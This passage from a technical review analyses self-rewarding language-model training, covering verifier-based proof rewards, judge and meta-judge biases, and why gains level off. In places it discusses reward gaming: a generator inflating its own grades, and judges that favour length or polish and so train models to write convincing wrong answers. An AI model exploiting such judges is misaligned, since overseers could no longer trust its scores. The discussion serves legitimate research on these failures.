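$R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_{\text{score}}$ is 1 minus the absolute difference between that score and the generator's own score, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ measures the quality of the self-analysis.

When the verifier gives a proof a score of 0, the generator gets a reward of 0.24 if it also gives the proof a 0 and explains the flaw well, but no reward if it gives the proof a perfect 1. A correct proof with an accurate self-analysis gets the full reward of 1. The generator therefore does best by finding and fixing errors before it finishes, and by reporting any it can't fix.

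In the original loop, a generous grade could get an answer chosen. Here the generator's self-grading is rewarded only for matching the verifier, so inflating the grade brings no benefit. The method therefore depends heavily on the quality of the verifier, whose skill came largely from the expert scores and ratings described earlier.

In each iteration, the researchers trained the verifier first, then initialized the generator from it. From the second iteration, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined proof writing and verification. The final model can do both, and did so in the competition tests.

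For each competition problem, the model began with 64 proofs and wrote 64 analyses of each. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms in these analyses, for up to 16 iterations or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for high-school students. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

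These results reflect the search as well as the training. The competitions also took place before DeepSeek released the model, so the problems were already public.

### A gold medal at IMO 2026

An NVIDIA system officially entered IMO 2026, so it faced new problems and the competition's own graders marked its proofs. It scored 30 out of 42, one point more than it needed for gold. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* how they built it from three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a Chinese model got full marks the same year. The NVIDIA result is more useful here because Moshkov and colleagues give a detailed account of the training and of the judges' errors.

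One of the three versions was the standard release. The researchers gave the second supervised training on about 415,000 examples of writing, revising and checking proofs, with initial proofs from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They trained the third by reinforcement learning, mostly following DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design but dropping the reward for accurate self-grading, so the generator learned only from its proof's score. The self-grading reward was evidently not essential for a gold medal, but Moshkov and colleagues did not test whether it would have helped.

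During the competition, the two specially trained versions each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it got full marks all 16 times. The researchers tested this rule on 300 proofs by comparing its verdicts with those of a jury made up of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The system would have accepted 12.4% of the incorrect proofs using only the reinforcement-learning version's eight judgments, and 4.5% using only the supervised version's. Requiring full marks from both reduced this to 1.1%.

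But the rule also rejected 81.3% of the correct proofs. That is tolerable in a search, because a rejected proof can still be revised, whereas accepting a false proof can end the search on that problem. *AdvancedMathBench* uses a similar rule with a single verifier, accepting a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks.

Unanimity doesn't protect against an error that all the judges share. All three Nemotron versions gave one accepted proof full marks in every judgment, but the jury gave it 0 points because it relied on an invalid symmetry argument. In the competition, the system's verifier and the outside jury both estimated the system's total at about 32 points, even though the jury's judges came from several companies. Both gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which received one point each from the official graders.

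### How much came from outside labels?

All these systems use a model's own outputs or judgments somewhere in training, but they get information about correctness from different places:

| Method | What determines the reward or preference | Outside information about correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Original loop | The model's grades | Human rankings used to select the seed gradings |
| Process-based Self-Rewarding | The model's comparisons of steps | Human step labels and o1's verdicts, used before the first round |
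| ScPO | Votes among the model's answers | Known answers used to choose settings and checkpoints |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A separately trained verifier | Experts' scores for proofs and ratings of analyses |

ScPO comes closest to improving reasoning from the model's own outputs alone. Process-based Self-Rewarding also used no new labels during its rounds, but people and o1 had indirectly taught the judge it used. DeepSeekMath-V2's competition results depend on human-graded proofs. The Nemotron results are harder to classify, because Moshkov and colleagues report no new human grading of training proofs but relied heavily on DeepSeek's models.

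Rewards from a judge can sometimes train a model nearly as well as rewards from an answer key. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares reinforcement learning runs that differed only in their reward. After 100 GRPO steps, a model trained with a calibrated judge scored 76.8% on MATH500, and a model trained with the answer key scored 76.9%. The starting model had scored 72.2%, and random rewards raised that only to 72.8%, so the judge's rewards carried useful information.

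The difference between the judge and the answer key has a 95% confidence interval from −1.75 to +1.50 points, so either could still have a modest advantage. On AIME 2025, training with the answer key gave 13.1% and training with the judge gave 10.8%, but a test with only 30 problems is weak evidence. The runs were also short. Over longer training, the judge may begin to fail as the model learns to write more convincing wrong solutions, while the answer key would stay correct.

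## Does self-judgment get better or worse over rounds?

In the original run by Yuan and colleagues, the model's grading improved slightly over two rounds. In a four-round run on a smaller model, agreement with human rankings was about the same at the end as at the start. The meta-judge, which was meant to improve the grading, became heavily biased after one round of training.

The result also depends on what the model's judgments are compared with. By the end of the four-round run, GPT-4 agreed more often with the model's choice of best and worst answer, but the model's rankings of human-written answers matched people's rankings no better than before.

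### The original run

Yuan and colleagues tested the judge on held-out Open Assistant data, in which people had ranked an average of 2.85 answers to each instruction. The model scored every answer, and the researchers compared its ranking with the human one. They used five measures, including Spearman's correlation. Like Kendall's tau, it measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

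| Measure | SFT baseline | After seed training | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers in the human order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Instructions with every answer in the human order | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers graded 5 that people had ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
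| Kendall's tau | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

Most of the improvement in pairwise accuracy came from human data. Adding the evaluation examples, which depended on human rankings, raised accuracy by 13.6 points, and the two self-rewarding rounds added another 3.0.

Measured by Kendall's tau, more of the improvement came from the two rounds (0.071) than from the evaluation data (0.020). Ties probably explain why this differs from the accuracy result. Without ties, an accuracy of 81.7% would correspond to a tau of about 0.63, roughly twice the reported value. Yuan and colleagues don't explain how they counted ties, but the accuracy figure probably leaves them out. If so, accuracy measures how often the judge ordered two responses correctly when it scored them differently, while tau measures how much of the full human ranking it reproduced.

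The test set is also small, with about 190 instructions, so the rise from 13.1% to 14.3% in fully correct rankings amounts to about two instructions. With roughly 500 pairs, an accuracy near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, which is larger than the gain from the two rounds. But all five measures ended higher than after seed training, so a small real improvement is likely.

After round 2, a perfect grade of 5 was still a poor sign that an answer was the best available. In more than half of the cases where the model gave a 5, people had ranked another answer higher.

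The wording of the rubric made a bigger difference than any of the training. With the SFT baseline as the judge, accuracy was 65.1% with the additive rubric and 26.6% with the multiple-choice rubric that Yuan and colleagues had tried first. Scores from the multiple-choice rubric had a Spearman correlation of −0.18 with the human ranking, so they tended to go against it.

### Four rounds on a smaller model

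*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports a similar test on 190 held-out Open Assistant prompts with 580 human-written answers. It covers both the meta-rewarding model and the self-rewarding baseline. The figures show how often each model ordered two answers as people had:

| Stage | Meta-rewarding | Self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62.81% | 62.81% |
| After evaluation data | 63.20% | 63.20% |
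| After round 1 | 57.73% | 63.04% |
| After round 2 | 66.64% | 64.14% |
| After round 3 | 63.35% | 60.23% |
| After round 4 | 62.96% | 61.48% |

Neither model's agreement was better after the rounds than before them. The evaluation data added only 0.4 points, compared with 13.6 in the original run. Llama-3-8B-Instruct may have already learned most of what those examples could teach from its extensive instruction training.

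The first round of judge training lowered the meta-rewarding model's agreement by 5.5 points. Agreement peaked after round 2, the last round of judge training, and most of that gain was lost while the model trained only on answers. The peak and decline would fit a temporary benefit from judge training, but the initial drop does not.

Ties account for part of that drop. If each tie counts as half a match in the main figures, the judge gave equal scores to about 35% of pairs after round 1, compared with about 10% before the rounds and 9% after round 2. The paper also reports agreement without ties, which still fell in round 1, from 64.59% to 61.98%, then rose to 68.33% after round 2.

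Each figure in the table has a margin of error of about 4 points because there are only about 600 pairs. The change from 57.73% to 66.64% is probably real, but the differences between the starting and final scores are too small to interpret.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the later decline occurs because the judge is tested on answers written by people but trained on the model's own answers, which become less like human ones as training continues. The judge could therefore get worse at ranking human answers and still label the model's answers well. To check this, they also tested the judges on answers written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4 as the reference.

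### Fixed pairs and self-chosen pairs

The researchers ran this check in two ways. In the fixed-pair test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 compared them in both orders. They kept the 170 pairs on which GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times and had every judge rank them.

In the self-chosen test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven answers to each prompt. Each judge scored all seven and picked its highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so each had its own set of pairs. GPT-4 then compared the two answers in each pair.

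| Stage | Fixed pairs, meta-rewarding | Fixed pairs, self-rewarding | Self-chosen pairs, meta-rewarding | Self-chosen pairs, self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 55.95% | 55.95% | 61.03% | 61.03% |
| After evaluation data | 51.48% | 51.48% | 73.51% | 73.51% |
| After round 1 | 56.54% | 56.54% | 68.75% | 59.59% |
| After round 2 | 55.05% | 52.67% | 72.34% | 60.00% |
| After round 3 | 58.63% | 55.65% | 76.80% | 72.68% |
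| After round 4 | 57.44% | 52.97% | 79.33% | 78.42% |

The fixed-pair figures count a tie as half a match, and the self-chosen figures leave ties out.

Self-chosen pairs are easier because the judge picks the two answers it considers furthest apart. Suppose one of the seven answers to a prompt is excellent, five are ordinary and one misreads the question. A mediocre judge can probably find the two extremes, and GPT-4 will agree. The fixed pair for the same prompt could well be two of the ordinary answers, which are harder to rank.

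The self-chosen test is closer to the training loop, where the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become the training pair. But it is a weaker test of skill, because a judge's score can rise either from ranking answers more accurately or from ending up with easier pairs. Both tests also used answers from the starting model in every round. By round 4, the model was training on its own newer answers, which were probably closer to each other in quality and harder to rank.

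Leaving out ties also raises the scores on the self-chosen pairs. With ties counted as half, the meta-rewarding model's final score falls from 79.33% to 64.50%. This implies that about half of its pairs were ties, and that GPT-4 agreed with the model on about 39% of all pairs and disagreed on about 10%. The ties presumably come from GPT-4 changing its verdict when the order of the answers changed. If so, even the answers the judge rated best and worst out of seven were often too similar for GPT-4 to separate.

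Wu and colleagues highlight the meta-rewarding model's 12.34-point lead over the baseline on self-chosen pairs after round 2. Both runs had started at 73.51%, and the lead opened because the baseline fell to 60.00% while the meta-rewarding model fell only slightly. Two rounds later, the baseline had almost caught up without any training on gradings.

Agreement with GPT-4 on self-chosen pairs did not reliably predict how much the actor would learn next. The model after round 2 labels the answers for round 3, so the fall in the baseline's score left it with a much worse judge for round 3 by this measure. The baseline still gained 4.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 in that round, while the meta-rewarding model gained 2.8. In round 4, the baseline gained only 0.6 points and the meta-rewarding model gained 4.0.

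### How much can 170 pairs show?

The fixed-pair scores all lie between 51% and 59%. For a judge that agrees with GPT-4 on a fraction $p$ of $n$ pairs, the rough 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.57 \times 0.43}{170}} \approx 0.074$$

A measured score of 57% therefore means the true score could be anywhere from about 50% to 64%, so on its own it is only weak evidence that the judge does better than chance.

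Comparisons between models can be more precise because all the judges ranked the same pairs. A pair that two judges both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

After round 4, the meta-rewarding model led the baseline by about 4.5 points, or 8 pairs. The margin of error on that lead depends on how often the two judges disagreed, which Wu and colleagues don't report. Ignoring ties, if the judges disagreed on 40 pairs and the meta-rewarding model was right on 24, the margin would be about 7 points and the lead could easily be chance. If they disagreed on only 10 pairs and the meta-rewarding model was right on 9, the margin would be about 3.6 points and the lead would probably be real.

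The meta-rewarding model matched or beat the baseline on fixed pairs after every round. This is some evidence that judge training helped, but the four comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same pairs and the successive models are closely related. The improvement over the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct is even weaker evidence, because it is 1.5 points, or between two and three pairs.

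### The meta-judge's growing biases

Any bias in the meta-judge's choices directly enters the judge's training data. Wu and colleagues measured the meta-judge's preferences in the two rounds that used it. The meta-judge in round 1 was the model that had trained on the evaluation data, and in round 2 it was that same model after one round of training.

| How often the meta-judge preferred | Round 1 | Round 2 |
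|---|---|---|
| The higher grade, when the grades differed | 63.04% | 97.68% |
| The grading shown first, when the grades were equal | 47.79% | 87.75% |
| The grading shown first, when the grades differed | 41.12% | 56.18% |
| The grading shown first, overall | 43.92% | 68.11% |

In the tomato example, the round 2 meta-judge would almost certainly have chosen the grading that gave the overwatering answer a 5, and wrongly praised it as thorough, over the other two. The higher grade is sometimes more accurate, but it can't plausibly be right 98% of the time. A rule that always picked the higher grade would have made nearly the same choices.

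When the grades were equal, the meta-judge chose the grading in the first position 87.75% of the time. Each pair was judged in both orders, so a consistent verdict gives each position one win. The meta-judge must therefore have picked whichever grading came first, in both orders, for at least three-quarters of these pairs.

The weighting described earlier stops such verdicts from favoring one grading over another, but it can't recover the missing information. The judge's training pairs in round 2 must have depended mostly on which grading gave more points. Training on these pairs pushed the judge's grades towards the maximum.

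Surprisingly, agreement with human rankings was highest after this round. Generous scoring doesn't necessarily harm a ranking, because raising every answer's score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. The trained judge also began giving grades such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, although the rubric asks for whole numbers. Wu and colleagues note that these finer grades helped it separate answers of similar quality, which may be one reason ties became less common after round 2.

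The change in the meta-judge is still a serious problem for the method, because one round turned its moderate preference for higher grades into an almost automatic one.

### A judge that kept improving

The judge in *J-Zero*, a separate reward model whose own scores don't determine its training labels, improved steadily over ten rounds.

The researchers tested it on RM-Bench, which has three levels of difficulty based on style. The better answer is the more elaborate one in easy pairs and the plainer one in hard pairs, so a judge that rewards polish will get the hard pairs wrong.

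| RM-Bench pairs | Before the first round | After the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97.40% | 96.66% |
| Hard | 85.08% | 89.85% |
| All | 92.61% | 93.95% |

Accuracy on normal pairs, the middle level, barely changed. The judge's error rate on hard pairs fell by about a third, an improvement that the overall average understates. Errors on hard pairs also do the most damage in training, because a judge that rewards polish trains the actor to write fluent answers with flawed content.

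*J-Zero* doesn't treat the small decline on easy pairs as a meaningful loss. A decline would also be expected if the judge had come to rely less on style, since style is a cue to the right answer in those pairs.

Accuracy rose by 3.7 points in chat and 1.2 in mathematics, and hardly changed in coding or safety. The tasks that the challenger writes are most similar to chat, so the judge had the most practice with that subject.

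The J-Zero result shows that updating a judge during training doesn't necessarily make it worse. It doesn't show that a self-rewarding model's judgment would improve in the same way, because the J-Zero judge started with far more preference training than the judges in the original and meta-rewarding experiments, and its labels came from a different process.

### Does the judge need to change?

Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues ran a control that kept the seed-trained model as the judge in every round. Without it, their results don't show whether the updated judges produced better training data than the original judge would have.

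Stranges and Yang (2026) made this comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *What Is Missing*. Their judge writes a short critique of what an answer lacks. An embedding model then represents the meanings of the answer and the critique as lists of numbers. The more similar the lists, the higher the rating, on the assumption that greater similarity means less is missing.

In one run, a frozen copy of the starting model wrote the critiques. In another, the model being trained wrote them, so the judge changed throughout. Stranges and Yang expected training to be more stable with the frozen judge, because a changing judge keeps changing the standard the actor has to meet.

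GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's responses with the original Llama's on 1,000 prompts. The model with the frozen judge won 52.0% of comparisons, the one with the moving judge won 51.3%, and the one trained on random verdicts won 49.9%. None of these differences is statistically significant, and each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points.

The training also had little effect in either run. The DPO loss, which starts at about 0.69, fell by only 0.0059 with the frozen judge and 0.0033 with the moving one. The larger fall could mean that the frozen judge's preferences were more consistent and easier to learn, but it doesn't mean they were more accurate. The changes were too small for this experiment to detect much difference between the judges.

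In J-Zero, updating the judge did help, most clearly on open-ended tasks, as described earlier. The researchers also tried updating it with only one kind of preference pair at a time:

| Judge training, Qwen3-4B | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen judge) | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Solver's answer over challenger's answer | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| Combined answer over ordinary answer | 53.68 | 19.55 |
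| Both kinds of pair | 54.38 | 20.81 |

Each kind of pair helped on its own. Training on the combined answers helped slightly more, even though Claude Opus 4.8 disagreed with most of those labels in the first three rounds. The more reliable labels in later rounds may have made up for the early ones, or the judge may have learned something from them that Claude's verdicts don't capture.

The two comparisons of frozen and moving judges are compatible, because the judges changed for different reasons. J-Zero trains its judge directly, with labels that can contradict the judge's current judgments. The moving judge in the Stranges and Yang experiment changed only as a side effect of training the actor, so nothing trained it to be more accurate. The original self-rewarding loop is more like the second case, except that its judge was first trained on human-ranked examples.

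### Self-judges and outside judges

If a model's judgment improves so little, a separate judge might do better. The results are mixed and depend partly on how the evaluation treats response length.

In the meta-rewarding experiment, Starling-RM-34B did worse than self-judging. One round of training on its choices slightly lowered the length-controlled win rate.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran a longer comparison with Llama 3.1 8B. They kept the original loop but replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, an off-the-shelf judge model that comes in 6-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions. These are the results after four rounds, which the paper labels iterations 0 to 3, with GPT-4o as the evaluator:

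| Judge | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 19.69% | 19.92% | 8.8% | 5.66 |
| AutoJ-6B | 22.36% | 20.95% | 10.0% | 5.45 |
| AutoJ-13B | 28.94% | 19.59% | 13.8% | 5.58 |

Wang and colleagues describe AutoJ-6B as roughly comparable to self-judging and AutoJ-13B as significantly better. AutoJ-13B did produce a much higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and a higher Arena-Hard score. But its AlpacaEval 2 advantage largely disappeared after the correction for length. Its best length-controlled score, 21.43% after round 3, was only 1.5 points above the self-judge's best. Its MT-Bench score was slightly lower than the self-judge's.

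The gap between the raw and length-controlled scores suggests that training with AutoJ-13B led the model to write longer answers. Length may also have contributed to the Arena-Hard result. Starling appears to have favored longer answers too, so Wu and colleagues' result and Wang and colleagues' win rates may give opposite impressions of outside judges partly because only Wu and colleagues' result controls for length.

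Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own version of the loop, which takes many of its rejected answers from the starting model. After two rounds, judging with AutoJ-13B again gave a higher raw win rate than self-judging (35.40% vs. 29.44%) and a higher Arena-Hard score (22.4% vs. 14.6%), but self-judging did better on the length-controlled measure (27.94% vs. 19.87%).

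## Why does improvement stop after a few rounds?

Gains tend to shrink as rounds continue, even when an outside judge does the grading. The table shows how many percentage points each round added to the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate in three runs from earlier sections:

| Starting model | Judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Itself | 2.02 | 2.65 | 4.82 | 0.78 |
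| Llama 3.1 8B | Itself | 5.03 | 4.72 | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AutoJ-13B | 8.35 | 8.49 | 5.27 | 0.87 |

The levelling-off of improvement after a few rounds is called saturation. In these runs, improvement slowed but didn't stop completely, although the smallest gains could be noise. It also slowed with AutoJ-13B, a judge that stayed the same throughout training, so a deteriorating judge can't be the only cause.

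Researchers have proposed two main explanations. The judge's grades may crowd together at the top of the scale, or the chosen and rejected answers may become too similar for the model to learn much from them.

### Grades near the maximum

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge's average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds of judge training. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote all the answers in this test, so the grades rose because the judge had become more lenient, not because the answers had improved. One would expect this after training on the choices of a meta-judge that almost always preferred the higher grade.

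Scores are capped at 5, so an outstanding answer can score at most 0.9 points above an average of 4.1, but only 0.3 above an average of 4.7.

Suppose a model writes four equally good answers to each prompt and grades each one three times, giving either a 4 or a 5 at random. If the two grades are equally likely, all four averages tie on about 4% of prompts. If 90% of the grades are 5s, they tie on about 29%. Tied prompts produce no training pair. In the pairs from the other 71%, chance alone decides which answer is chosen, so the number of ties understates the problem.

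Ties don't always become more common in later rounds. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes a self-rewarding baseline in which Mistral 7B answered 5,000 prompts per round. After ties were dropped, 3,696, 3,588 and 3,646 pairs remained in the three rounds. The judge in that run was not trained on its own gradings, so the meta-judge may have caused much of the grade inflation in Meta-Rewarding. But the original self-rewarding run had no such training either, and its share of usable prompts still fell sharply in the second round.

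Judges often give high grades even before any self-rewarding, though this varies by judge. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested how often several judges, rating two answers separately, gave a strictly higher rating to the one GPT-4 preferred. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen judges gave most mathematical solutions close to 10 out of 10, while two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale.

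Closely bunched scores cause a different problem in GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation and so turns small score differences into large advantages. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, call the result "discriminative collapse". When they had a judge score the same group of answers repeatedly, the random variation in its scores was about as large as the differences between the answers, so GRPO would mostly be learning from noise.

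### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still be able to tell which is better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this by having GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. When it scored each answer separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it saw both answers and chose between them. On the 3,662 pairs that tied on separate scores even though the reference labels favored one answer, the direct comparisons were 78.5% accurate.

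A finer scale might not have achieved this, because GPT-5 could already give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values.

Comparison helped less consistently when choosing the best of four answers. Most of the answers also came from models that differed in size or instructions, so they were probably easier to tell apart than several answers from one model. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a different setting, where half the pairs tied when scored separately and 2.7% tied when the same judge ranked the items as a group.

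In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether comparisons also help in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write research reports, always with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and changed only how they turned its verdicts into rewards. In a tournament, answers to the same prompt compete in small groups, and winners earn points and advance. Each answer's reward depends on its total points from several tournaments with reshuffled groups. Before this training, the model scored 32.13 on their test.

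| Reward | After first pass through the data | After second pass |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| Separate rubric scores, GRPO | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| Separate rubric scores, GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Share of pairwise comparisons won | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournaments, best setting | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The model lost its entire gain during the second pass when the reward was one overall score, but it kept improving when the reward came from pairwise comparisons. Training on separate scores with GDPO, a GRPO variant for combining several rewards, worked as well as pairwise comparison, so scoring can work if the training method handles the scores differently.

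The tournament result is less certain than it looks, because it is the best of ten settings whose final scores ranged from 46.04 to 55.09. The 72-billion-parameter judge also did the final evaluation. Since this judge was fixed, larger than the model being trained and separate from it, the experiment doesn't show how well comparisons would work for a model that judges itself.

Another obstacle is the number of comparisons required. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28, and the number grows roughly with the square of the group size. Zhang and colleagues reduce it with a knockout tournament, in which it grows only in proportion to the group size. *ArenaFlow* (2026) has since adopted the same kind of tournament.

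Comparisons also need well-matched opponents. *QUEST* (2026), a system for training research agents, first had a judge score reports against a rubric, but about half the reports scored close to the maximum. It then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger teacher model. The model being trained lost nearly every time, so its rewards fell towards zero.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

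The second explanation concerns what the model can learn from a pair once the judge has labelled it. The gradient of the DPO loss shows how each pair changes the model's parameters. Let $g(y)$ be the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the answer's log-probability fastest. The reference model is fixed, so it contributes nothing to the gradient of the margin:

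$$\nabla m = \beta\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big]$$

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-(1-\sigma(m))$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\underbrace{\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big]}_{\text{direction}}$$

The weight is 0.5 at the start of every round, because the model and its reference are identical and the margin is zero. It falls as the model learns the pair, reaching about 0.38 at a margin of 0.5. The update direction raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If the gradients for the two answers are nearly the same, they mostly cancel and the pair has little effect.

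Wang and colleagues argue that this happens in self-rewarding. They represent the two answers by lists of numbers inside the model, $h_w$ and $h_l$, and prove that

$$\lVert g(y_w) - g(y_l) \rVert \le C\,\lVert h_w - h_l \rVert$$

where $C$ is finite for any given pair. They conclude that as the representations converge, the gradient vanishes and training collapses.

In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded the chosen and rejected answers from four rounds of self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B. Over those rounds, the gap between their grades shrank ninefold, and their representations became more similar.

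### Did training really collapse?

The baseline's win rates don't show a collapse. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose while the gap was shrinking, from 10.99% after the first round to 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69%. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 9.4% to 8.8% in the last round, but the drop is well within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues also ran the baseline on four other models, and all four raw win rates rose in the fourth round.

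The ninefold figure may also overstate how similar the answers became. GPT-4o-mini used the same five-point rubric as the self-judge, so if both answers in a pair were approaching the maximum score, their grades would have converged even if one was still clearly better.

The proof also has weaknesses. It treats an answer as a point in a continuous space, although text consists of separate tokens (words or parts of words). It shows that $C$ is finite for each pair, but not that $C$ stays below some limit as the model and the answers change. If $C$ grows while the representations converge, the gradient might not vanish.

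The shirt problem from the discussion of mathematics shows how similar answers can still have different gradients. Suppose two solutions are identical until the last token, which is 50 in one and 48 in the other. The gradients of the shared text cancel exactly, leaving

$$g(y_w) - g(y_l) = \nabla\,(z_{50} - z_{48})$$

where $z$ is the score the model gives each token before converting scores to probabilities. Adding more shared text would make the solutions more alike overall, but there is no reason why it should shrink this difference. The pair can still teach the model to prefer 50.

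A more likely problem is that the judge can't label similar answers reliably. Suppose it picks the better answer, $y_+$, over the worse one, $y_-$, with probability $p$, and its errors are random. At the start of a round, the average gradient is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,(2p-1)\,\big[g(y_+) - g(y_-)\big]$$

If each preference label is correct with probability $p$, the average gradient at $p = 0.8$ is 60% as large as it would be with perfect labels. At $p = 0.55$ it is 10% as large, even if each pair has a large gradient.

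### Gains would shrink even with a perfect judge

Wang and colleagues attribute the growing similarity to a loss of diversity, which other researchers have observed after preference training. The formula behind DPO suggests why repeated rounds would reduce diversity. The ideal update multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, so high-reward answers take up a larger share of the model's output each round.

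Suppose 20% of a model's answers are good, and a perfect judge gives them a reward of 1 and all others 0. With $\beta = 1$, each ideal update multiplies the odds of a good answer by about 2.7. The share of good answers rises to about 40%, 65%, 83% and 93% over four rounds, so the gains shrink after the second round. After the fourth round, if the model samples seven answers to a prompt, all seven will be good about 61% of the time, leaving no bad answer to reject.

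The run with AutoJ-13B was similar, with two large gains followed by smaller ones. Real training differs from the ideal update, which can only shift probability among answers the model might already give. Still, some saturation is normal when training succeeds.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a related loop in which the reward is the answer's own log-probability instead of a judge's grade. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal update squares every answer's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% move to about 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and the first reaches 98% after three. Their order never changes, so if the most likely answer is wrong, its probability still approaches 100%.

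Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this loop is stable and the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially. But they define failure as the model giving its own most likely answer a probability of 50% or less. The guarantee therefore covers the model's confidence, which can keep rising without its answers improving.

### Pairing new answers with old ones

Wang and colleagues propose a method called Temporal Self-Rewarding, which tries to keep the two answers in each pair different. It takes rejected answers from the initial model and chosen answers from a temporary "future" model. Each round has five steps:

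1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model grades all 14.
2. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
3. A copy of the current model trains on these pairs with DPO. This copy is the future model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model grades. If the best of them scores higher than the chosen answer, it replaces it.
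5. The current model trains on the updated pairs, and the researchers discard the future model.

The initial model is the model after seed training. In the first round it is also the current model, so its answers only enlarge the sample. From the second round onward, its answers serve as clearly worse rejected answers for training the current model.

The table compares final results on Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the evaluator:

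| Method | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69% | 19.92% | 8.8% |
| Old rejected answers only | 4 | 29.06% | 25.73% | 13.4% |
| Old rejected and future chosen answers | 2 | 29.44% | 27.94% | 14.6% |

The old answers alone account for nearly all the improvement in raw win rate. The future model mainly reduces the number of rounds needed to reach it. Its effect in the first round is hard to measure because the paper gives two length-controlled win rates for the full method in that round. The main results list 20.48% and the ablation lists 24.08%, though this discrepancy doesn't affect the final scores.

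Length may account for some of the difference. On AlpacaEval 2, the initial model's answers averaged 1,324 characters and the final model's averaged 2,063, so the rejected answer would often have been the shorter one. But the 8-point lead on the length-controlled measure suggests the answers also improved in other ways.

The method didn't stop improvement from leveling off. The version with old rejected answers only had raw win rates of 11.61%, 19.69%, 27.20% and 29.06% after successive rounds, so the last round added less than 2 points. The full method ran for only two rounds, too few to show when its gains would level off. Its advantage over self-rewarding was also much smaller on Llama 3.1 70B (33.66% against 32.91%), and that difference could easily be chance.

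### Was the comparison fair?

Wang and colleagues say that both methods used the same amount of computing because theirs ran for half as many rounds. Each round of their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, includes two DPO runs, so the total number of DPO runs was equal, but the number of answers probably differed.

Temporal Self-Rewarding generates and grades 21 answers per prompt, or 210,000 answers over two rounds of 5,000 prompts each. If the baseline sampled seven answers per prompt, it generated 140,000 over four rounds of the same size, so the new method generated 50% more. The paper also describes splitting 20,000 prompts into five equal sets, which would mean 4,000 per round, but the ratio would be the same.

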